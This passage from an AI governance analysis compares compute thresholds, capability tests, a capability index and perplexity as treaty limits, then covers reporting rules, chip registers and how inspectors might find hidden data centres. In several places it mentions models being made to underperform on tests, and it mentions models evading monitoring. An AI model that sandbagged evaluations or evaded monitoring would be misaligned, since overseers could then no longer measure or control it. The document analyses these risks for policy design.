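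President Biden's 2023 executive order addressed this with a separate reporting threshold of 10²³ FLOP for models trained mainly on biological sequences, a thousand times lower than its general threshold. Evo 1 would have fallen below that threshold too. The order in effect sorted models by kind and then by size, as the chemical schedules do with BZ and thiodiglycol. A treaty could add more such classes, but a threshold low enough to cover Evo 1 would still be a crude test of which biological models are dangerous, because a model's capabilities depend heavily on the genomes in its training data.

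This gap matters less for MIRI's draft treaty, which is aimed at superintelligence. A treaty meant to prevent engineered pandemics would need other controls, such as checks on orders for synthetic DNA, whatever its compute limits were.

### Testing for dangerous capabilities

Evaluators can test a model's abilities directly instead of relying on training compute as a proxy. They can test, for example, whether it can break into computers, deceive people, acquire weapons or copy itself to other machines. A technical report by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes a test in which novices simulate the main steps of a biological attack, some with access to the model and some without. The evaluators measure how much more often the people with access succeed.

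Test results are hard to turn into legal limits. Luca Righetti, whom Scholefield and colleagues cite, points out that a model that fails a test of biological knowledge is probably safe in that respect, but one that passes isn't necessarily dangerous, because answering questions is much easier than making a pathogen. Righetti wants evaluators to first ask which result would persuade policymakers to halt development, then design a test that could produce it. Miotti and Wasil would avoid some of this difficulty by requiring developers to provide positive evidence that a model is safe.

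Models can also become too capable for existing tests to measure. Understanding AI notes that about 6.5 per cent of the questions in the MMLU benchmark contain errors, so a model cannot legitimately score much above 93 per cent, and companies have stopped reporting MMLU scores. Harder tests stay useful for longer, but models can outgrow them too. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that METR, an independent evaluator, found that Claude Mythos Preview could work on tasks for at least 16 hours and was near the limit of what METR could measure without new tasks. Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, wrote in a call for research proposals that capability evaluations were "not on track for the role they are expected to play".

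Test results also come late for a treaty, even if evaluators start on a partly trained model. Developers can lower a score by giving the model poor instructions or by training it to fail. A foreign inspector would need extensive access to the model to rule that out, and both governments might object. The developer's government would be letting a rival handle its best system, and the inspector's government would reveal what its own experts know by using a good test for weapons knowledge.

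### A single capability score

Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* merges many benchmarks (standard tests for AI models) into one scale. It borrows a statistical method from school examinations, called item response theory, in which the expected score s of a model on a benchmark depends on the gap between the model's capability C and the benchmark's difficulty d:

s = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − d)))

The number a measures how sharply the benchmark separates weak models from strong ones. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50 per cent. The statisticians estimate all these numbers together from a large table of results, so they can compare two models tested on mostly different benchmarks and keep using the scale after one benchmark becomes too easy.

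The index reflects changes that a count of pre-training operations would miss. Epoch AI found that after the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, the best score rose by 14 points a year, compared with 6 among models without such reasoning.

A limit on the index would be hard to apply fairly. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gives OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra an overall score of 166 and Claude Fable 5.1 a score of 164. On software engineering alone, Astra scores 164 and Fable 167. A treaty that set the limit at 165 would prohibit Astra and allow Fable, even if negotiators were worried about hacking. The scores are also uncertain. Epoch AI's 90 per cent interval for o1-mini, one of the first reasoning models, is about five points wide, equal to more than four months of progress at the recent rate.

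Companies could raise a model's score on the index by training it on the benchmarks, or lower the score by making the model underperform. Under a treaty, they would have a strong incentive to lower it. They can also produce their own versions of the index. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, an analysis of Claude Mythos Preview, points out that Anthropic's scores include internal benchmarks and so are not directly comparable with public ones. An international body could run the tests itself, using secret questions, but it would struggle to get access, as it would with tests for dangerous capabilities.

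### The dispute over perplexity

In November 2026, OpenAI's leaders suggested perplexity as a measure between compute and capability. Jakub Pachocki, the company's chief scientist, argues in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) that the intelligence of modern AI comes mostly from learning to predict (or, equivalently, compress) a huge body of data, and that other methods mainly harness the result. Pachocki therefore wants developers to compare the perplexity of their models after pre-training. A passage quoted in Davidmanheim's *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (2026) proposes "common limits", based on perplexity and other measurements, that companies would not cross until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. Eight days later, *People must remain in control of the future*, an OpenAI essay signed by Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, called for limits on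 how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people.

Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities when the loss (the logarithm of perplexity) falls to between 0.68 and 0.70. A loss of 0.69 means a perplexity of 2, at which predicting each token is about as uncertain as predicting a coin toss. These values are far below those in DeepMind's formula because OpenAI measured them on computer code, which is more predictable than most text.

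Perplexity has an advantage over compute. If a developer finds a way to reach the same loss with a third of the operations, the compute count falls by two thirds but the perplexity is unchanged. The developer can also measure loss throughout pre-training, forecast it from smaller runs and stop before it crosses a limit. OpenAI published the loss figures for 13 of its models. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) calculate for METR that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast. A regulator who watched only the size of training runs could have missed this acceleration.

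The meaning of the acceleration is less clear. Radar Digital reports that measures of capability did not speed up as much. Mowshowitz observes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, have nearly the same perplexity, so most of OpenAI's progress in that period must have come from later stages of training. The philosopher Toby Ord suspected that the recent drop was partly an artefact of testing on code, which newer models see more of in training.

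Kaplan replied for Anthropic on 4 December that loss is an excellent research tool but has three drawbacks as the basis for a limit. The Chinese news report *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (凤凰网, 2026) summarises them. Loss doesn't capture the gains from reinforcement learning, so a cap could have stopped GPT-4.5, which scored 137 on Anthropic's index, before o3, which scored 149 with a worse loss. Developers can easily make their loss look worse without weakening the model. A cap on pre-training would also push them to use more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan considers more likely to produce models that depart from human intentions. Anthropic uses thousands of environments for this training and has evidence that faulty ones contributed to some recent incidents.

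A compute cap that counted all stages of training would weaken that last incentive. It would probably still have led to the same mistake about GPT-4.5, though, since that model's pre-training run was much larger than GPT-4o's.

Kaplan's list omits a problem with comparing models from different companies. Davidmanheim notes that Anthropic divides text into more tokens per word than OpenAI does, which lowers its perplexity per token. Suppose two models predict a 100-word passage equally well, each with a total loss of 91. If one splits the passage into 130 tokens and the other into 170, their losses per token are 0.70 and 0.54. A limit of 0.60 would allow one and stop the other. Measuring loss per character instead of per token solves this.

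In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov made that kind of correction and estimated how much a cap would slow progress. He studied 19 reasoning models with public weights, released between January 2025 and July 2026. Among models with equal perplexity, scores on Epoch AI's index rose by 6.9 points a year, compared with 13.3 points a year for the best open models. Progress at fixed perplexity was therefore 52 per cent as fast, with a margin of error from 35 to 75 per cent, so a cap might roughly halve the speed of progress. The result did not depend much on whether the test text was code or prose, which weakens Ord's objection. But Ivanov doubts that the estimate would apply to closed models, particularly once a cap gave every company a reason to concentrate on post-training.

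Ivanov also gives a comic example of gaming the loss measure. A model that never outputs the letter Z has an infinite loss on any text that contains one, because −ln p grows without limit as p approaches zero, yet the model can be arbitrarily capable. Inspectors would notice this, but a company could do something subtler. To check a reported loss, inspectors would need to take the model as it was after pre-training and test it on text the developer had never seen. They would also need proof that the developer went on to improve that same model.

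| Measure | What it captures | When the figure is available | Easiest way to game it | What a foreign inspector needs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Operations spent on all counted stages | Before training, as an estimate | Split runs, use hidden chips or distil | Access to chips and their records |
| Dangerous-capability tests | Performance on selected harmful tasks | During or after training | Make the model underperform | Extensive access to the model |
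| Epoch Capabilities Index | General performance across benchmarks | During or after training | Make the model underperform | Access to the model and secret questions |
| Perplexity | Quality of pre-training | During pre-training, with forecasts before it | Worsen the predictions artificially | The pre-trained model and unseen text |

Kaplan would track loss together with the finished model's overall capability, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. Independent evaluators would have access to the companies' internal processes. A government might require that of companies under its own laws, but an agreement between the United States and China would mean letting each country's experts watch how the other's most valuable models are made.

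### Which tier compute supports best

Compute is best suited to setting the lower limit of the supervised tier. There, inspectors only have to decide which runs to examine, and they must decide before training begins, when there is no trained model to test. They can correct an unnecessary referral within weeks. Even a weak correlation between compute and danger saves them work, and none of the alternatives is as easy to check from the hardware. Once a run has started, capability tests and measurements of loss are better evidence than the size of the run, so a treaty should let inspectors stop training based on what they find. The MIRI draft already gives its technical body this power.

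The evidence for the free tier is weaker, and how strong it needs to be depends on the treaty's aim. Scaling laws and years of experience both suggest that nobody will build superintelligence from scratch with 10²² FLOP using today's methods. But they don't show that a genome model trained with that much compute would be safe, or that a small model that has learned from a much stronger one would be.

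A ban relies most heavily on training compute as a measure of danger, because evaluators have no later chance to correct a mistake. Drafters can defend a ban at 10²⁴ FLOP as a precaution, provided the treaty also controls research and post-training and negotiators accept losing many harmless models. A cap of 10²⁷ FLOP is much harder to defend as a safety limit, now that Anthropic has reached the frontier with less than a tenth of that amount.

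## What each tier would have to declare

Any draft treaty with a supervised tier needs reporting rules, because inspectors can examine a training run before it begins only if someone tells them about it. The proposed rules range from handing over a run's complete code and data to reporting a single figure for its compute. The MIRI draft requires governments to do the reporting. A company would presumably file its documents with its own government, which would pass them to the treaty's technical body.

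### Supervised training runs

Scher and colleagues would require a government to report any training run above 10²² FLOP before it starts. The report would have to include all the training code and data, and an estimate of the total FLOP. The technical body could ask for any other document about the run, and could refuse the run if its staff did not get enough access to the data.

Staff may view the data only under supervision, either at the training site or through a secure channel that the technical body has approved. Logs record who looked at what, safeguards prevent copying, and inspectors may not take data or storage devices away. According to the commentary, training data can include medical records, banking details, trade secrets and classified material. Staff would also have to search the data with software or check samples, because a run of 5 × 10²² FLOP might use 4 trillion tokens,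 which would take one person tens of thousands of years to read.

After the report is submitted, training can start only once American and Chinese inspectors at the site both approve the run in writing. The draft gives them no deadline. Developers often adjust settings during training, so the technical body approves a set of small changes in advance. The government reports each change when the developer makes it.

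Once the run starts, the technical body may monitor it and request checkpoints, which are copies of the model's weights saved at intervals. It may also request the finished model and test it, either at its own facilities or on a monitored cluster. If the results are worrying, it can pause a whole class of training runs as well as the one it tested, so one model that is unexpectedly good at hacking could delay many other companies.

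### The list of permitted techniques

Before approving a supervised run, inspectors check that the code uses only techniques on the whitelist. The draft does not include a whitelist, but its definition of AI methods suggests what one would cover: the model's architecture, the algorithm that adjusts the weights, reinforcement learning methods, and how the developer selects and generates data, splits text into tokens, and divides work among chips.

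The whitelist also helps enforce the ban on research. Scher and colleagues reason that an unfamiliar method in the code would be evidence that someone had done restricted research. A developer might find such a method in small experiments that need no approval, but could not openly use it in a supervised run.

The list's effect would depend on how precisely it describes each technique. If an entry covered reinforcement learning in general, developers could make large improvements while using only listed techniques, but if it specified every setting, they would need a new entry for routine adjustments. The list could also expose trade secrets. A company that wanted to keep using a secret method would have to show it to the technical body, and an entry detailed enough for inspectors to apply might reveal the method to competitors who consult the list.

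### Registers and notices for chips

Governments would have to declare all covered clusters, those above 16 H100-equivalents, whether or not anyone plans to train a model on them. Each government would have to submit a register of these clusters within 120 days of the agreement taking effect and update it at least every 90 days. The register would give the location, type and quantity of the chips, their serial numbers where available, and the connections between them. The connections help show whether a cluster is suited to training.

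Governments also give 14 days' notice before anyone moves AI chips, and the technical body must approve the move. Inspectors may watch the move and require records of everyone who handled the chips on the way. In an emergency, a government may move the chips first and notify the technical body and the Executive Council as soon as it can.

A broken chip counts as a working one until the technical body certifies its destruction. Otherwise a government could report chips as scrapped and send them to a secret site. Inspectors supervise the destruction, and nobody may salvage or resell parts without permission. Large data centres would have to file this paperwork regularly because chips often fail. When Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B on about 16,000 H100s, faulty GPUs interrupted the run 148 times in 54 days.

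| Tier in the MIRI draft | What the government declares | When |
|---|---|---|
| Free: runs up to 10²² FLOP | No report on the run | – |
| Supervised: runs from 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP (10²³ for post-training) | Code, data, estimated FLOP and any other documents requested | Before the run |
| Supervised: during and after the run | Pre-approved changes; checkpoints and the final model | When the developer makes a change; on request |
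| Prohibited: runs above those limits | Any such run the government discovers, which it must also halt | On discovery |
| Free: clusters up to 16 H100-equivalents | No entry in the register | – |
| Supervised: covered clusters | Location, type, quantity, serial numbers and connections | Within 120 days, then at least every 90 days |
| AI chips that someone plans to move | The planned transfer | At least 14 days before |
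| Broken or surplus chips in covered clusters | Their destruction, under supervision | Before they leave the register |

Some reporting duties in the free tier apply regardless of size. Each government must open controlled research to review and set up a secure channel for reporting and containing restricted discoveries that researchers make by accident. Suppose a university laboratory runs an experiment of 10¹⁹ FLOP and finds a way to train general-purpose models with a tenth of the usual compute. The laboratory did not have to declare the experiment, but it should report the discovery through that channel and may not be free to publish it.

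### Reports and licences in the other plans

Miotti's treaty would require much less of governments, which would report the amount and location of "large concentrations of advanced hardware" to the relevant international authorities. It defines advanced hardware as chips that can be used to build AI systems above its lower threshold of 10²¹ FLOP. A single H100 at full speed could reach that threshold in about 12 days, so almost any AI chip seems to qualify. The treaty does not specify how many chips make a large concentration or how often governments must report them.

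This proposal puts more emphasis on warnings. Governments must tell the United Nations Security Council when they suspect anyone of developing highly dangerous AI. Developers must share evidence of dangerous development, insights about dangerous capabilities, and suspected violations of the treaty. These duties could reveal a danger that a FLOP estimate would miss, such as an unexpected skill in a small model. But they also require developers to report themselves under a vague standard, and a company that wanted to keep selling its model would have a reason to decide that a new skill was not dangerous.

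The first phase of *A Narrow Path* aims to prevent anyone from developing superintelligence for 20 years. National regulators would license training above 10²⁵ FLOP and could shut down a run or permanently revoke a licence. A company would therefore show its plans to its own government instead of a rival government, which is easier to accept. But other countries would have to trust that regulator's judgement, because they would have no inspectors on site to approve the run.

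Aguirre would have each country that hosts large-scale training collect reports on the total compute used to train and run models. He also proposes metered licences for chips. If each licence covered only a small amount of computing, the renewal requests would serve as a running declaration of how much the chips had computed.

Aguirre combines compute limits with graded safety standards. The Future of Life Institute (2025), a campaign group he co-founded, describes a similar system that sorts AI by how far it combines autonomy, generality and intelligence. Depending on the tier, a developer might have to register a training run or get a safety plan approved in advance. Before releasing the model, the developer might also have to submit a safety case, a structured, evidence-backed argument that the system is safe. These requirements would provide more relevant information than a FLOP total,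 but officials would have to place a model in a tier before anyone knew what it could do.

The European Union's AI Act, which is already law, requires a company to notify the European Commission within two weeks of meeting the threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP, or of learning that its model will meet it (Article 52). Companies allocate compute in advance, so they usually know this before training ends. The company does not need permission to train, and it may argue that its model does not pose systemic risks despite meeting the threshold.

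According to the Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, the Act also requires providers of models with systemic risk to report serious incidents without undue delay, but the scope of this duty is legally uncertain because it depends on one definition. MIRI's declarations, by contrast, are meant to stop dangerous models from being trained.

| Rules | What triggers a report or licence | Who receives the report or application | Is permission needed to train? |
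|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | A run above 10²² FLOP or a covered cluster | The technical body, which informs the United States and China | Yes, from both countries' inspectors |
| Miotti | Large concentrations of hardware or suspected dangerous development | International authorities or the Security Council | Each state decides |
| *A Narrow Path* | A run above 10²⁵ FLOP | A national regulator | Yes |
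| Aguirre | A model above 10²⁵ FLOP or 10¹⁸ FLOP/s | A national regulator | Yes |
| EU AI Act | A model above 10²⁵ FLOP | The European Commission | No |

Governments could start with lighter declarations before they agree on any limits. In the second stage of Scher and colleagues' suggested path to a treaty, the United States and China would exchange confidential annual reports on their most consequential AI systems. The reports would cover each system's purpose and capabilities, the hardware that runs it, and the location and capacity of data centres. They would leave out model weights and algorithms, so each side could learn how useful the exchange is before it had to reveal any code.

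### Reporting how a company divides its compute

Declaring individual training runs does not show what a company does with the rest of its chips. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026), who work at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, propose Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures. AI companies would regularly publish what share of their compute goes to each purpose, and an independent auditor would check the figures. The proposal is aimed at companies and is not part of a treaty.

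A company would first log every job on its chips. Each entry would record the hours of chip time, the type of chip, the dates and the user. For research jobs, it would also list the code, the datasets, and any other jobs or AI agents the job started. For jobs that answer customers' questions, it would record whether the company later uses the answers for training.

The company then converts the hours to a common unit, such as H100-equivalents, and sorts the jobs by purpose. The most important category is capabilities research and development, which covers any work that makes AI more capable, even if the work also improves safety. In Dean and Larsen's example, this category takes 64 per cent of the compute. Serving customers takes 19 per cent, and another 2 per cent goes to serving customers whose conversations feed into training. Safeguards against misuse take 4 per cent, other research takes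 4 per cent, and 7 per cent is idle.

The public report might come out every two weeks. It would explain the method, estimate the error and describe perhaps 30 randomly chosen projects from outside the capabilities category, so readers could judge whether the company had sorted them honestly. Dean and Larsen suggest that companies first publish the report in the safety framework that California's SB 53 requires, and later in financial disclosures, where a false statement would have more serious consequences.

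These disclosures would reveal research that stays below the threshold for declaring a run. Under MIRI's assumptions about speed, a cluster of 2,000 H100-equivalents can perform about 2.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP in two weeks. A company could divide that into about 260 experiments of 9 × 10²¹ FLOP each, and it wouldn't have to report any of them under the MIRI draft. An allocation disclosure would show that the whole cluster was used for capabilities research.

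Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, argues that disclosing compute allocation matters even if governments can block large runs. If researchers keep improving their methods while they wait for approval, capabilities could jump when a run finally goes ahead, or another country could steal the methods and use them first. Lifland also argues that requiring approval for runs works only if auditors can account for all the compute, since a developer could otherwise carry out a forbidden run on unmonitored chips.

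But a single illegal run can be too small to notice in shares of compute. For a company with a million H100-equivalents, a run of 10²⁴ FLOP would take about 17 minutes and use less than 0.1 per cent of its compute over two weeks. Dean and Larsen think their basic method is too weak to verify a slowdown if companies are trying to evade it, but that additional measures could limit the error to about 6 per cent. That could be accurate enough for the 15 per cent cap on capabilities work that they discuss when announcing the proposal, but far too coarse to reveal a run of 10²⁴ FLOP at such a company.

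*There is no need for mutually trusted chips* makes the related objection that totals such as a model's training FLOP, or the split between training and inference, are not enough to guard against covert development. It calls for tamper-resistant evidence about each job and measures against hidden jobs. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) gives a more optimistic assessment of what is feasible, listing the amount and allocation of compute among what governments can verify now or in the near future.

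The two kinds of declaration could use much of the same information. The MIRI draft already lets the technical body require operators of covered clusters to declare their workloads, and the body may rerun some jobs to check what they declare. Inspectors could add up the same logs to see how much of each cluster was used for research.

### One company and three training runs

Suppose a Canadian company owns a cluster of 2,000 H100-equivalents and wants to train a 2-billion-parameter model to draft legal documents. Training it on 4.2 trillion tokens would take about 5 × 10²² FLOP.

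The cluster is already on Canada's register because it is far above the limit of 16 H100-equivalents. Canada has reported the cluster's location, chips, serial numbers and connections, and updates the entry at least every 90 days. The site must accept continuous monitoring, and the company may have to declare the jobs it runs.

For the new model, the filings and approvals would go as follows:

1. The company gives the Canadian government its training code, access to its data and its estimate of 5 × 10²² FLOP.
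2. Canada reports the run to the technical body, whose staff examine the code and data and may ask for more documents.
3. The technical body approves a set of small changes that the company may make during training.
4. American and Chinese inspectors come to the site, compare the code with the whitelist, and each approve the run in writing.
5. The company trains the model. Canada reports any of the pre-approved changes the company makes and provides checkpoints on request.
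6. The technical body may ask for the finished model and test it.

If the company buys another 200 chips for the project, Canada must also give 14 days' notice of the delivery and wait for approval.

At the speed Scher and colleagues assume, the run would take only seven hours. The technical body would have little time to receive a checkpoint, test it and order a pause, so most of the protection would come from the review before training starts. Inspectors could gain time by making the company run its chips more slowly. At a tenth of the speed, training would take nearly three days.

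| | 5 × 10²¹ FLOP | 5 × 10²² FLOP | 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tier for the run | Free | Supervised | Prohibited |
| Time on this cluster | 42 minutes | 7 hours | 12 days |
| Cluster on the register | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Report with code, data and FLOP estimate | No | Yes | Only for an exception |
| US and Chinese approval | No | Yes, in writing | Either can veto an exception |
| Whitelist applies | No | Yes | Yes, if the run goes ahead |
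| Checkpoints on request | No | Yes | Yes, if the run goes ahead |

The smallest run would take place on a monitored cluster, so inspectors might learn about it even though Canada would not have to report it. If the company used 16 H100s in an office instead, the run would take less than four days, and neither the run nor the chips would appear in a declaration.

To train the largest model, the company would need one of the exceptions, such as those for medical technology. Drafting legal documents is not a named example, so the technical body's Director-General would have to judge the project safe, and either the United States or China could still veto the exception. If the company started without permission, Canada would have to stop the run and report it as soon as it found out.

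The other plans would treat the company differently. Miotti's treaty would ban the largest run and put the two smaller ones in its supervised tier, where the company must show that it follows Canada's safety rules. All three runs are below the training thresholds in *A Narrow Path* and Aguirre's plan, but the company's cluster exceeds both plans' thresholds for computing speed. Its 2,000 H100s reach about 2 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s, which is 20 times the speed at which *A Narrow Path* requires a licence and twice the speed at which Aguirre's remote permissions begin.

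### Trade secrets

The most obvious objection is that companies would have to reveal what makes their models valuable. Scher and colleagues list leaks of sensitive information among the drawbacks of their agreement. Besides the rules on viewing data, they rely on the example of the IAEA. Its agreements with governments require it to take "every precaution to protect commercial and industrial secrets", and according to their commentary, IAEA staff face criminal penalties for leaks.

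The draft protects models better than code. No government may access a model that its own side did not train, unless the owner agrees. But another article requires the technical body to pass all information it receives or generates, unfiltered, to the United States and China. That seems to include the training code in the company's report. The data is safer, because staff view it under supervision and should have no copy to pass on. The confidentiality rules would therefore protect the Canadian company better from its competitors than from the American and Chinese governments.

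The draft also has an emergency exception that lets the Director-General share detailed information with governments or the public, without the owner's consent, if this may be necessary to reduce the chance of human extinction.

Better technology could reduce how much a company has to reveal. *Keep the Future Human* describes attested training, in which the hardware produces cryptographic proof of the code, data and amount of compute a developer used to train a model. Inspectors could use this proof to confirm that the developer ran the code they had approved. Someone would still have to check that code against the whitelist, but they could do so in a secure room without keeping a copy.

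Tools for verifying AI workloads are not ready for a treaty today, according to *Recent work on AI workload verification* (David (in Somerville), 2026), a survey whose writer does not claim to be an expert. The survey suggests that a treaty to pause training now would probably mean shutting down data centres and relying on inspectors and satellites, and that better tools would allow the data centres to reopen.

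### Military facilities

The draft gives military data centres lighter inspections, but its article on registers does not exempt them. A defence ministry with more than 16 H100-equivalents would have to declare where the hardware is and what it consists of, and the technical body would pass the entry to the United States and China. A government might refuse to declare this for fear of giving an enemy a list of targets.

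Scher and colleagues point out that governments have exchanged such information before. Under the 1991 START treaty, the United States and the Soviet Union used a classified agreement to share the coordinates and site diagrams of their strategic weapons. But those two countries exchanged similar secrets, whereas the MIRI draft would have France reveal its military clusters to the United States and China without guaranteeing France the same access to theirs.

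A supervised run at a military site would raise another problem because the technical body must have access to the training data. If the data included intelligence reports, the ministry could show them to foreign staff, remove them or abandon the run. The lighter inspections apply to chip monitoring and do not expressly relax the rules for approving a run.

### The work of approving every run

The technical body might receive far more reports than it could handle. Under MIRI's assumptions about speed, 1 per cent of the AI chips in operation at the end of 2025 could complete about 100,000 runs of 5 × 10²² FLOP a year. If a pair of inspectors, one American and one Chinese, could approve two runs a week, the body would need about 1,000 pairs to keep up. By comparison, the OPCW carried out 200 industry inspections in 2024.

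The real number of runs would probably be much lower, since many developers would shrink their models to stay in the free tier. The draft by Scher and colleagues also reduces the work. The technical body can presume approval for safe types of model, and it can require governments to gather chips in fewer places so that inspectors travel less. It must also develop better monitoring technology. Scher and colleagues do not estimate how many runs would need approval, so it is hard to tell whether these measures would be enough. If they weren't, the supervised tier could become a ban in practice, because nothing in the draft lets a developer start while waiting for an answer.

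### Approval by rival powers

Under the draft, either the United States or China can refuse a training run, and inspectors do not have to give a reason. An inspector could block a foreign company's model to protect a competitor at home. The company's government could dispute the refusal, but the Executive Council decides by consensus, so the country that refused the run could block a ruling against itself.

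Scher and colleagues answer that the two countries are the leading AI powers, that no agreement would work without them, and that each will insist on checking compliance to its own satisfaction. Having few decision-makers also lets the coalition act quickly, and other influential countries could join the council later. Each of the two countries also has some reason for restraint, since the other could retaliate by refusing its companies' training runs.

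A country without a veto cannot protect itself by retaliating. Canada cannot refuse an American or Chinese training run, so its companies would depend on the goodwill of both governments. Requiring countries to decide by a deadline and give written reasons would help, because other members could then see whether a country was refusing runs on safety grounds or to protect its own companies.

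## The lowest tier and what inspectors can find

A government can declare only the chips it knows about, and it may choose to leave some out. The chance that anyone notices depends largely on the number of undeclared chips. A site with 100,000 H100s is a large industrial plant, while 16 H100s fit in one server cabinet. Drafters therefore have to consider what inspectors can find, as well as what is dangerous, when they set the bottom of the supervised tier. If they set it below what inspectors can find, honest owners will still declare their clusters, but anyone who hides one will run little risk of being caught.

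### Three problems of enforcement

Koopmanschap and Barten of the Existential Risk Observatory, a non-profit, start from the principle that a treaty's enforcers must control any computing capacity large enough to break it. They divide this into three problems: stopping the owners of monitored chips from using them for forbidden work, getting every new chip into a monitored facility, and finding existing chips that nobody has declared. For each problem, they look for an enforcement breaking point, the threshold (in FLOP or a similar unit) below which a policy no longer works.

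They find no point at which a lower threshold would make monitored chips impossible to inspect. Inspectors watch each chip individually, so lowering the threshold only makes the work more expensive, and as a last resort they can cut a building's power. New chips are also manageable while so few companies can make them. For example, only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron produce the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need. Nobody could build a secret factory for advanced AI chips today, and if that changed, the factory would still be easier to spot than the small data centres it supplied.

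Undeclared chips are harder to deal with, because smaller sites are less conspicuous and there are more ordinary buildings that look like them. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that enforcement would fail here first. They say that neither *Keep the Future Human* nor *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* includes any measure for finding undeclared sites.

### What gives a data centre away

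Chips turn nearly all their electricity into heat. Removing the heat from 10,000 H100-equivalents, which draw about 10 megawatts, takes rows of cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers, although the building needs only about 2,000 square metres. In the United States, 43 per cent of commercial buildings above 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, but only 3 per cent of smaller ones do. A row of towers beside a small building therefore stands out in a satellite image, but sites with fewer chips can use the same cooling equipment as their neighbours.

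| H100-equivalents | Power | Cooling visible from outside | Data centres of at least this size | Time to reach MIRI's training ban |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers | 335 to 1,325 | 1.2 days |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers, as on hospitals and supermarkets | No separate estimate | 12 days |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | Ordinary air-conditioning units | 10,000 to 30,000 | 117 days |
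| 16 | About 0.02 MW | Nothing distinctive | No estimate | 2 years |

The worldwide counts come from a 2023 study by Konstantin Pilz and Lennart Heim. They are probably too low, because the study missed many Chinese sites and many that companies run for themselves. MIRI estimated the times using its usual assumptions about speed.

The best evidence for a limit near 10 megawatts is a program by Joshua Clymer that looks for data centres in satellite images. In Clymer's test, it recognised every data centre above 10 megawatts and missed all four below (0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 megawatts). Four sites are a small sample, and a program that found half of all small data centres would still miss four in a row about 6 per cent of the time. But searching a whole country is harder than passing a test, because false alarms add up. If a program wrongly flagged one in a thousand ordinary buildings, a search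 of a million would leave inspectors with 1,000 wrong addresses.

Electricity records have a similar weakness. Data centres draw a steady load day and night, unlike most commercial buildings, so an electricity supplier can notice a 10-megawatt site. But smelters, paper mills and cryptocurrency mines also draw steady loads, and the US government has identified 137 cryptocurrency mines in the United States. A 0.1-megawatt load would not stand out, since it is typical of millions of American businesses. Inspectors also need the supplier's cooperation, which a government hiding a data centre could refuse. The records are most useful alongside satellite images, because a building that looks ordinary from above may use a suspicious amount of power.

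Both methods detect power use, while the treaty drafts limit computing speed. According to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), the computing that chips do per watt grows about 1.6-fold each year. If that continued for five years, a 10-megawatt site, the smallest that satellites reliably reveal, could hold about 100,000 H100-equivalents, ten times the computing speed of the same site filled with H100s.

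### Tracing chips to their owners

Inspectors can also start from sales. Koopmanschap and Barten use Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*, a database built from company reports and analysts' estimates. It gives a world total of 20.2 million H100-equivalents, of which 15.7 million have a known owner. The total is higher than the 16 million in operation at the end of 2025, probably because Epoch AI counts chips when the seller delivers them, which can be months before anyone switches them on.

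Of the remaining 4.5 million, 1.12 million belong to Chinese companies that the database does not list separately. The other 3.36 million belong to smaller companies and unknown buyers. Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could trace much of this, which would leave perhaps a million H100-equivalents unaccounted for. They treat that as a rough upper limit on the size of the largest hidden cluster. A million H100-equivalents could also fill 100 sites of 10,000 each, or 10,000 sites of 100 each.

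Knowing who owns a chip does not reveal where it is. Epoch AI had located only 15 per cent of the 20.2 million chips, though it was looking only for large sites. Its directory, *AI Data Centers*, covered 75 sites in August 2026. Epoch AI warns in 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* that the many data centres below 100 megawatts "could add up to significant levels of AI compute".

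Chips can also change hands after the recorded sale. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought about 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025 despite American export controls, with a 90 per cent interval from 290,000 to 1.6 million. Indictments and press investigations cover fewer than 300,000. To estimate the rest, Epoch AI assumed that authorities and journalists uncover about a quarter of such smuggling, a figure it based partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud.

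A treaty might work better than the export controls have. Reselling the smuggled chips is legal inside China, but if China joined a treaty, its government would have to look for them. However, the chips would already be in the country when the search began, and their sales records would list someone else as the owner.

### How reliable the 10,000 figure is

Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that their figure of 10,000 H100-equivalents rests on a single piece of open research. That research is good evidence that investigators can find sites of that size, but it does not prove that they cannot find smaller ones, since intelligence agencies may have better unpublished methods. Scher and colleagues, who did not run their own test, similarly think intelligence services could probably locate sites of around 10,000, are unsure about 1,000, and expect the search to become quite difficult below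 100.

The figure also assumes that nobody is trying to hide the site. If someone is, Koopmanschap and Barten say that inspectors cannot rule out hidden facilities of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, though one at the upper end would be difficult to conceal. They say this question is under-investigated and the uncertainty is large. They also don't consider legal and commercial obstacles, or how the United States and China would check each other's enforcement. The real detection limit could therefore be well below 10,000 H100-equivalents for a careless company and well above it for a determined government.

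### How MIRI would enforce a limit of 16

Koopmanschap and Barten consider sites with 10,000 H100-equivalents mostly detectable, which is 625 times MIRI's limit of 16. Many clusters between these sizes could break the training ban within weeks or months.

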